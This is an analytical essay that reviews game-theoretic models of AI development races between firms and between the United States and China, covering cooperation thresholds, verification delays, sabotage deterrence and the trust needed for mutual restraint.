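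Stafford and colleagues compare the AI race to a foot race. A runner who is neck and neck with the leader might not risk being caught cheating, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up. A runner in between can still win, but only by cutting the corner. In an AI race, the leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the trailing rival causes a disaster.

The two models give different results for ties because they treat capability differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability only helps a team win, so a laggard that catches up makes the contest closer and both sides less careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge also makes a given version safer, so a laggard that catches up has a better alternative to gambling. American export controls that keep China behind could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how far behind China is and how much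 its weaker systems can do. Experiments described in a later section offer some evidence on how people behave when they fall behind.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

A developer can also observe what its competitor does and change course. Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which centres on this ability, on 24 September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies endorsed slowing down. Their model has two firms that care only about profit. Each can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. "Pacing" means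 keeping level with the threshold.

The result is clearest if the hazard, λ, is the same everywhere above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival does. Profits grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore brings both firms extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β), but also exposes them to the hazard λ. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the extra growth is 0.5.

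If λ is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and pacing can't last. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, for example, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing only 0.34, but a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too. If λ is above 1, which is the value of (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

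None of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. The low range is a deadlock, at least for the firms (the public, which would also suffer in the disaster, might prefer pacing). The middle range resembles a stag hunt, in which the firms need assurance more than penalties. The temptation to cheat disappears because the rival sees a burst of speed immediately and responds before the cheater has built up a lead.

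The prisoner's dilemma returns when a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between when a firm builds a new model and when its rivals learn of it, which lets the firm race in secret and keep its lead. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09, so the firms need to detect cheating roughly seven times as fast. At hazards above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

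This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals often raises the danger, because the two papers concern different kinds of knowledge used at different times. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong a rival is and can't respond to anything it does afterwards. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn what a rival is doing and can retaliate. An inspector who confirms that a state is keeping to an agreed limit provides this second kind of knowledge. Also reporting how close that state is to overtaking its rivals would provide the first kind, which could make the race worse if the agreement later collapsed. Armstrong and colleagues' finding is therefore some reason to design inspections that check compliance and disclose as little else as possible.

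Safety research helps restraint when it lets developers advance safely at a higher speed, but it can undermine restraint when it only makes recklessness a little less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing because it raises g, so firms give up less growth by staying safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and a hazard of 0.3 becomes enough to sustain pacing. But if research instead reduces the hazard above the threshold, say from 0.6 to 0.4 with g still at 0.5, firms that might have paced will race. On this point their model agrees with that of Stafford and colleagues, who find that safer technology can bring on a race.

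The value of g may be low. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of checking it is not, because checking takes human time and experience. They expect firms to find it profitable to deploy systems nobody has properly verified, leaving others with much of the risk. If safety work runs into the same shortage of human attention, the threshold will advance slowly compared with capability, and it will take a greater hazard to make firms hold back.

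Fudenberg and Koh's firms also have to agree on where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, and real developers disagree about both. Even in the model, firms already well past the threshold won't always slow down. At a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they keep racing, because waiting would expose them to the same hazard without the growth.

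## RAND's 2025 model of the United States and China

In Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND, each of the two countries chooses between a baseline pace (restraint) and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk (racing). Because the countries have only these two choices, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it is possible to state exactly when the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

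### The line between two games

In the one-round version, both countries choose a speed at the same time, and exactly one builds AGI first. That country receives A, and the other receives B, its gain from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If one holds back while the other races, the country that holds back has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half.

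If either country races, both bear a shared cost c when AGI arrives, whichever of them builds it. This cost represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict. It can be read as an expected cost. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each country, a c of 10 means that racing raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point.

Abraham and colleagues give formulas but no figures. The numbers below are invented, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

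| Payoff | Formula | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (race alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
| R (both hold back) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 35 |
| S (hold back alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |

Subtracting R from T gives what a country gains by breaking mutual restraint:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, so the country gains from cheating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With these numbers, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

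If the rival is racing, the gain from racing too is P − S, which equals (0.5 − x)(A − B). The shared cost, c, drops out because the danger exists whatever the second country does. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing as long as there is any advantage to being first. Both countries still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, by a margin of c.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16 and a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game) when c is above 16. A country that cheats on a rival that holds back gains 6 at c = 10 and loses 9 at c = 25.

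At c = 10, the game also becomes a stag hunt if either B rises above 50 or x rises above 0.375. B could rise that far if the second country can copy the first quickly, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Abraham and colleagues suggest that x could rise that far if hasty development caused small accidents and the public reaction slowed the hasty country down.

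A deal to share the benefits would also work. If the winner promises to hand over slightly more than 15, A falls to just under 85 and B rises to just over 35, and neither country gains by cheating. But the winner would have to keep this promise once it had AGI and the other country did not.

Fear of domination moves the line the other way. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so the loser still benefits from AGI. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that coming second would be much worse than that. If B is −100, the line moves from 16 to 40, and the game at c = 25 becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

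The model assumes that one reckless country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Without that assumption, racing is not always the best reply to racing. Suppose that a second racer adds a further cost of 20 to both countries. At c = 10, the payoff when both race (P) falls from 50 to 30, below the 34 that a country gets by holding back alone (S), and the game becomes chicken. At c = 25, P falls to 15, below S at 19, and each country does better to hold back whatever the other does. In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues call chicken generally unrealistic for AGI, but that judgement holds only if the second racer adds little danger.

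### When AGI could arrive in any round

Governments can change their choice of speed many times before anyone builds AGI, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race with repeated rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect an interim return on their investment and play again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-round game, and the race ends.

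Each country gets an interim return of C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it gets F and the other gets E. The exact value of E doesn't affect what follows as long as it is no larger than D.

In an example with c = 10, C = 5, D = 3 and F = 6, mutual restraint would fail if each country had to commit to one speed until AGI arrived. A country that raced alone would do better than under mutual restraint, both in every round before AGI and when AGI arrived. But countries that can watch each other can also make threats, and Abraham and colleagues consider Nash's threat of permanent defection after a single breach.

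A country that always cooperates can expect

0.5A + 0.5B + pC/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds that pass before AGI arrives, which is one at p = 0.5 and a quarter at p = 0.2. A country that breaches the agreement can expect

0.5A + 0.5B − c + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + pD/(1 − p) + p(F − D)

A country that breaches the agreement improves its chance of being first only if AGI arrives in that same round, because its rival races from then on. Neither country will hold back again, so the shared cost c applies whenever AGI arrives. At p = 0.5, cooperating is worth 65 and breaching 62.5, so the agreement holds. At p = 0.2, cooperating is worth 61.25 and breaching 64.15, so the agreement fails.

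| Effect of a breach on the country that commits it | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of being first this round | +8 | +12.8 |
| More dangerous AGI when it arrives | −10 | −10 |
| Change in interim returns | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Total | −2.5 | +2.9 |

The threat works less well as AGI gets nearer, because the side that cheats is more likely to win before its rival can respond. The break-even value of p is about 0.37, so the agreement in this example holds until the chance of AGI arriving in the current round exceeds about 63 per cent. A smaller shared cost lowers that threshold, to about 29 per cent at c = 2. At c = 25, the agreement holds at every value of p.

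The length of a round depends on how quickly a country can detect a breach and respond, so faster detection raises p even if AGI is no further away.

Abraham and colleagues keep p the same in every round but acknowledge that AGI may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. A foreseeable fall in p would damage cooperation more than the example suggests. If both countries know that p is 0.5 in this round and will be 0.2 in every later one, they will race from the next round on, whatever happens now. Holding back now is then worth about 57.9 and racing about 61.4, so cooperation unravels from the end, as it does in a game of a hundred rounds. An agreement may therefore be more likely to hold if the countries are uncertain about when AGI will arrive than if everyone believes the same forecast.

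The interim returns matter much more when AGI is far off than when it is close. As AGI gets further off and p approaches 1, an agreement can last only if C is greater than D, meaning that the countries earn more from cautious progress than from a race. Abraham and colleagues offer no evidence that C is greater, and it may not be, since firms can charge more for more capable models. If C is 3 and D is 5, the agreement in the example fails at p = 0.5 and fails by a wider margin at p = 0.9, because the countries give up income in every round they wait.

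Restraint also never delays AGI in this model, because p is the same at both speeds. Racing changes only who builds it and how dangerous it is. Many people who want to slow AI development hope to gain time for safety research, a benefit the model omits.

### China may not want the same thing

Both countries in the model have the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues warn that this may be wrong, citing signs that the United States cares more about building the most advanced models and China more about putting them to use. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) devotes part of a report to whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

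Suppose that China values first place at 60 and second place at 40, while the American payoffs stay as they were and c is 10. China's payoffs are then T = 44, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 36, which are the payoffs of a stag hunt. The United States is still in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever China does. Against a racing United States, China gets 40 by racing and 36 by holding back, so it races too, and each country ends up 10 worse off than under mutual restraint. One country with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is therefore enough to leave both worse off. But only the United States would cheat on an agreement, so penalizing it by a little over 6 would be enough to protect the agreement.

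The outcome changes again if racing costs money. Abraham and colleagues assume that the extra chips, electricity and researchers a country uses to race cost it nothing. If racing instead costs each country 5, China gets 36 by holding back while the United States races, and 35 by racing too. The United States still races, because that gives it 61 instead of 60. By racing alone, it imposes a loss of 10 on both countries for a gain of 1. Rendall and colleagues advise Washington to work on safety both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Their advice makes most sense in a case like this one. It would be riskier if China's ambitions were greater than they looked, or if an American lead persuaded Beijing to put a higher value on coming first.

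### What each government believes

The two governments also have to hold the same beliefs about AGI. If Washington puts c at 10 and Beijing puts it at 25, both race, just as they do when their interests differ. They can race even if they agree. If each puts c at 25 but thinks the other puts it at 10, each expects the other to race, and the best response is to race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that an agreement needs common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each government must know the risk, know that the other knows it, and so on.

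Common knowledge will be hard to reach. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. Disbelief doesn't necessarily make a government race, though. A government that thinks AGI is mostly hype will put a low value on both the danger and the prize, and the model's result depends on how the two compare.

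For the same reason, the dividing line does not depend on the one-round model's assumption that AGI is certain. If there were only a 40 per cent chance that anyone could build it, the gain from racing and the shared cost would both shrink to 40 per cent of their size.

But treating AGI as certain also excludes from the model any agreement not to build it. Suppose both countries could stop work altogether, and each values a world without AGI at 40. If one cheats while the other stops, the cheater is sure to build AGI first. At c = 10, the payoffs are T = 90, R = 40, P = 50 and S = 10, a deadlock in which each country does better if both build than if both stop. At c = 25, they are T = 75, R = 40, P = 35 and S = −5, a prisoner's dilemma. At the lower value of c, a government could sincerely want a treaty on safer development but see nothing to gain from a ban.

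Washington also has less direct control over the speed of American AI development than it does in the model, because a president who promised restraint would have to impose it on private firms. In the game with c = 25, Beijing does better by holding back only if it believes the chance of American restraint is above 64 per cent. Even if Beijing fully trusted the president, it could doubt that the firms would obey.

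In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a programme would give the US government more of the control that the model assumes, but its purpose would be to race China to AGI.

### Sabotage as a temptation and as a threat

A country can also improve its chances by damaging its rival's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds this choice to a game between the United States and China. In the one-round version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

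Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can make cooperation possible in Abraham and colleagues' model, but it worsens the rivalry in Root's. Sabotage may explain the difference, because a country that has lost its data centres is less able to punish the attacker in the next round, which is a reason to attack first. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation only when he includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

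AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, are more hopeful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that the threat of sabotage could stop states from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe the proposal as rivals responding to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

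A nuclear attacker has to fear retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out why an AI race is different. In the nuclear case, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the value that victory must have before a first strike is worth it:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. With π = 0.5 and I = 10, V* is 1,020 when D is 1,000 and 2,020 when D is 2,000, so a state has less reason to start a war that would be more destructive. In the paper's AGI race, nobody can strike back at the winner, and waiting does not lower the risk of catastrophe. D therefore drops out, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter states from racing.

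The same thing happens in Abraham and colleagues' model, but only to a country that is sure its rival is racing. A country that expects restraint still has c to lose. MAIM would give a racing country something to fear whether it expects its rival to race or to show restraint.

### When a state would carry out the threat

Adding sabotage to the RAND game, with more invented numbers, helps show how the threat of it could either prevent a race or start a fight. Let c be 10, and suppose an attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the rival's project. If it succeeds, the attacker builds AGI safely and gets 100, and the victim gets 20. If it fails, the attacker gets what it would have got by holding back. In both cases, the effort of attacking and the risk of war reduce the attacker's payoff.

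A country that races and then suffers such an attack has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 20, or 29.2, far less than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint. So the threat of attack deters racing if the rival believes it. Whether the rival should believe it depends on how much the attacker would lose by attacking.

| Cost of an attack | Payoff from attacking a rival that holds back (60 without an attack) | Payoff from attacking a rival that races (50 from racing too) | Best course |
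|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 66.8 | Attack either way |
| 35 | 57 | 51.8 | Attack only a racer |
| 45 | 47 | 41.8 | Never attack |

At a cost of 20, a country gains from sabotaging even a rival that is keeping its word, much as in Root's mutual sabotage. At a cost of 45, the threat of sabotage is not credible, because a country facing a racer would rather race too. MAIM works as intended only at costs between 32 and 36.8. If the chance of success is below about 62 per cent, MAIM fails at every cost, because any attack worth making against a racer would also be worth making against a country that holds back. Retaliation for an unprovoked attack could widen the range, but only if the victim can tell who attacked it.

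*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible attacks, from hacking and tampering with models up to destroying data centres or chip supplies. It says that a stable standoff would require each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. States may lose that ability as developers improve their security. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat will rest entirely on missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Better security would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but it would also remove the least violent way of enforcing MAIM.

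A missile threat between the United States and China is hard to believe because both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage, citing the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a strike would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

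By that point p would be low, so the threat of racing forever afterward would be a much weaker deterrent. The threat of attack would be most believable then, but a false alarm would also be most dangerous. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could then become a target or a cause of war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

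## The argument that the race is a problem of trust

If racing is dangerous enough to the racer, neither state needs to threaten the other with sabotage or war to keep it from racing, because each would rather hold back as long as the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is true of any race to superintelligence that a government would have good reason to enter. It calls the game a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

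### Why the prize and the danger grow together

Katzke and Futerman start from what supporters of an American race already believe, which is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that its builders would lose control of it. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent and arrive suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress.

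A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack before its rival finishes the project, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The United States would be safe from this if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but its power use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. China might also refrain from attacking because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Chinese spies could eliminate the American lead by stealing the technology, but if they can't steal it, China has more reason to attack.

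On the same assumptions, loss of control becomes worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army is the worst one to lose control of, and control methods that work on weaker systems are more likely to fail if capabilities jump. Even if the methods work, the few people who direct the system will have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. If they are right, this weakens the argument that the United States should win the race in order to protect democracy.

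They conclude that a state would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, and illustrate the game with T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would regard as a disaster whether or not China kept control. Building carries the smaller risk, so the United States builds. The game is still a stag hunt, because if the United States were certain of Chinese restraint, waiting would carry no risk and building would still carry a 10 per cent risk. But waiting is the safer choice only if the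 United States is more than 90 per cent certain that China will hold back.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that states care mainly about survival. A state that wants only safety from winning has no reason to race when others don't, however small the risk, but it might accept some risk if it also wants wealth and influence.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, calculates how much risk such a state would accept. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one state builds it and keeps control, that state gets W and its rival gets L = −W. With probability q, the builder loses control and both states get D, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so the chances of gaining and losing W cancel out, leaving only the risk of D.

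The figures below use W = 1 and D = −9.

| Payoff | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (build alone) | (1 − q)W + qD | 0.5 | −1 |
| R (neither builds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both build) | qD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| S (only the rival builds) | (1 − q)L + qD | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 20 per cent. The change comes where building alone is worth no more than not building. Writing |D| for the size of the loss, that is where

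(1 − q)W = q|D|, which gives q = W/(W + |D|)

Above this threshold, neither state gains by breaking mutual restraint. The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the people who fear AI are right, building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act. A state that kept a treaty would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent. In this model, that is correct only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If catastrophe is much worse, the danger from a state's own system is enough to deter it from building one at a far lower probability,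 even without the threat of retaliation.

The cost of losing does not appear in the threshold, although fear of losing is the usual reason given for racing. It did matter in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because AGI always arrived in that model and a country that kept the agreement could still come second. Two states that keep an agreement not to build AGI have no race to lose, so in this respect a ban is easier to sustain than a slowdown.

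The value of winning matters a great deal. One commenter on the post noted that a leader who would otherwise age and die might hope that superintelligence would let him live more or less for ever. If winning is as good for him as catastrophe is bad, he will accept any risk below 50 per cent. Winning could also benefit one state more than it harms the other, which makes the game a deadlock if the risk is low enough. With L at −0.5 and q at 1 per cent, each state gets about 0.16 if both build and 0 if neither does.

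Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and the post takes the public statements of AI company heads as a sign that an agreement with China is possible given their own views. But if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma at exactly 10 per cent, and an agreement at that level of risk would need almost perfect trust.

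### How sure a state has to be of its rival

In the RAND game with a shared cost of 25, where T = 51, R = 60, P = 35 and S = 19, a country should hold back only if it is at least 64 per cent confident that the other will. Suppose each government is 60 per cent confident. Each expects 43.6 from holding back and 44.6 from racing, so both race and get 35. Neither wanted to cheat, because each would have got 60 from mutual restraint and only 51 from racing while the other held back.

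The required confidence is the point at which holding back and racing have the same expected payoff. For any stag hunt, it is

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

P − S is what a state gains by racing when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. In the RAND game, P − S is 16 and the denominator equals the shared cost c, so the required confidence is 16/c. It is 94 per cent when c is 17, 64 per cent when c is 25 and 16 per cent when c is 100.

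Katzke and Futerman say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and that verification could therefore be far from perfect. The formula supports only part of this. If T, the payoff for racing alone, were 9.9 instead of 2 in their table, the required confidence would be 91 per cent, even though that gap would be unchanged. A shared danger reduces the need for trust by making racing alone less attractive, and it has to do so by a wide margin.

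The same formula can be applied to the LessWrong model, again with W = 1 and D = −9.

| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed if losing costs 1 | Confidence needed if losing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 44% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

Fear of losing reappears in the last column. It makes holding back alone worse, so a state needs more assurance before taking that risk, but the fear can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

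Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two governments could establish trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. Rationality wouldn't be enough, because a rational government that expects a race will also choose to race. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Two rational states could remain in that position. At a 20 per cent risk in the LessWrong model, each gets −1.8 when both build, and either would fall to −2.6 by stopping alone. They can end the race only if each comes to expect the other to stop.

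### When the leader would pause and the laggard would not

So far the two states have been equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one can be ahead. The model has four variables: the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. Each state either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 0 if the winner's advantage is at its maximum, and some of the benefit if the advantage is smaller. A catastrophe does each state harm of C, which can be greater than 1.

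They assume that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their main evidence is a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the experts' combined estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. Median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. The 15 per cent is therefore a judgement rather than a survey result, and it covers a wider class of disasters than extinction.

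Take two evenly matched states, with the winner's advantage at its maximum and uncertainty at the lower of the two levels in the paper (0.1). Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent, a gain of 0.32. But 15 per cent of its wins now end in catastrophe, and each of those costs it the prize of 1 as well as C. It prefers to pause if

0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C) > 0.32

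which holds when C is above about 1.6. To pause against a rival that is racing, it needs C to be above about 8.9. Between those two values, both states pause or both race, depending on what each expects. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Trust". Below 1.6 is "Preemption", where both race, and above 8.9 is "Safe Harmony", where both pause whatever the other does.

Their fourth world, "Subversion", needs a clear leader. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If C is 2, the leader does better to pause even if the laggard races, with an expected payoff of 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. The laggard does better to race against a paused leader, since racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The chance of catastrophe is then almost 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced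 and zero if both paused.

More trust would not help here, since the leader pauses anyway and the laggard races because it wants to. An agreement has to change the laggard's incentives, as in the unequal race that Armstrong and colleagues described. In this example, the laggard would pause if coming second safely were worth about 0.35 instead of nothing, so a credible promise to share the benefits could be enough.

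The boundaries between the worlds move a long way when the assumptions change. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, evenly matched states need C to be above 2.9, not 1.6, before mutual restraint is stable. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers that boundary to about 0.8 and the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2. This uncertainty variable measures how far luck can decide the race, roughly the reverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. For the same reason, the "moratorium" in the model is a pause for safety after which somebody still builds superintelligence, so the results are of little use for judging a permanent ban.

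Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit later that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues point out that in early 2025 the Trump administration set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of those working on AI. Two of the seven people who wrote the moratorium paper also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. This affiliation is a reason to treat their reading of the political trend with care, though it does not affect the mathematics.

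### Breakout, disbelief and disagreement

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who said he had heard about the countries plan, dismissing the idea of a safety treaty in 2024. He argued that any government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that a delay of a few months could leave it behind permanently. Either side could restart work, set its AI systems to improving their successors, and reach superintelligence before the other could respond. He thought such a "breakout" was too easy for any agreement to be stable, and noted that climate treaties had struggled with what looked like a much simpler problem.

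In a stag hunt, a state has no incentive to break out of an agreement alone, even if it could do so easily. At a 20 per cent risk, it would get −1 instead of 0. But a pause is meant to make AI safer, which may change the payoffs. If researchers cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, breaking out alone would be worth 0.5, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. By achieving its purpose, the agreement would give both sides a reason to break it. The danger would be greatest if one state made the breakthrough in secret, because it would know that the risk had fallen while its rival was still holding back out of fear.

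Rendall and colleagues argue that states should share what they learn about safety, since none of them gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would remove the secret advantage and make any race less deadly. But once the risk was low enough, both states would still face a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement would need penalties as well as trust.

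Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to build a "healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety when the time came. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China refrained from a preventive war while the lead grew, and if the United States then pressured or disarmed China without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in an administration that has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance".

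A government may also not believe in the danger. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, it has the payoffs of a stag hunt only if it considers catastrophe at least 49 times as bad as winning is good. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to someone who rules the danger out, but it doesn't provide another estimate to replace the government's 2 per cent.

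In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that even officials who accept that the risk of catastrophe is in double digits might run it rather than lose. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the LessWrong model with a 20 per cent risk, a state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe still has no reason to build if its rival holds back, but it must be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

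Rivals may also estimate the danger differently, and then both can end up racing, as they do in the RAND game. The problem grows with the number of developers because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that their system is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that very few states have the computing power and talent to compete, which may keep most such projects out of the race for now.

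### If coming first does not bring domination

All these arguments depend on first place being very valuable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would give one state control over the others. If AI improves in small steps, the state with the best system may be able to dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not a rival one step behind. Military strength may also continue to depend on manufacturing large numbers of drones and other weapons.

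A rival can also close the gap by theft. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and only level five can withstand the most determined state hackers. Competitors can even pay for ordinary access to a model and train their own systems on its answers.

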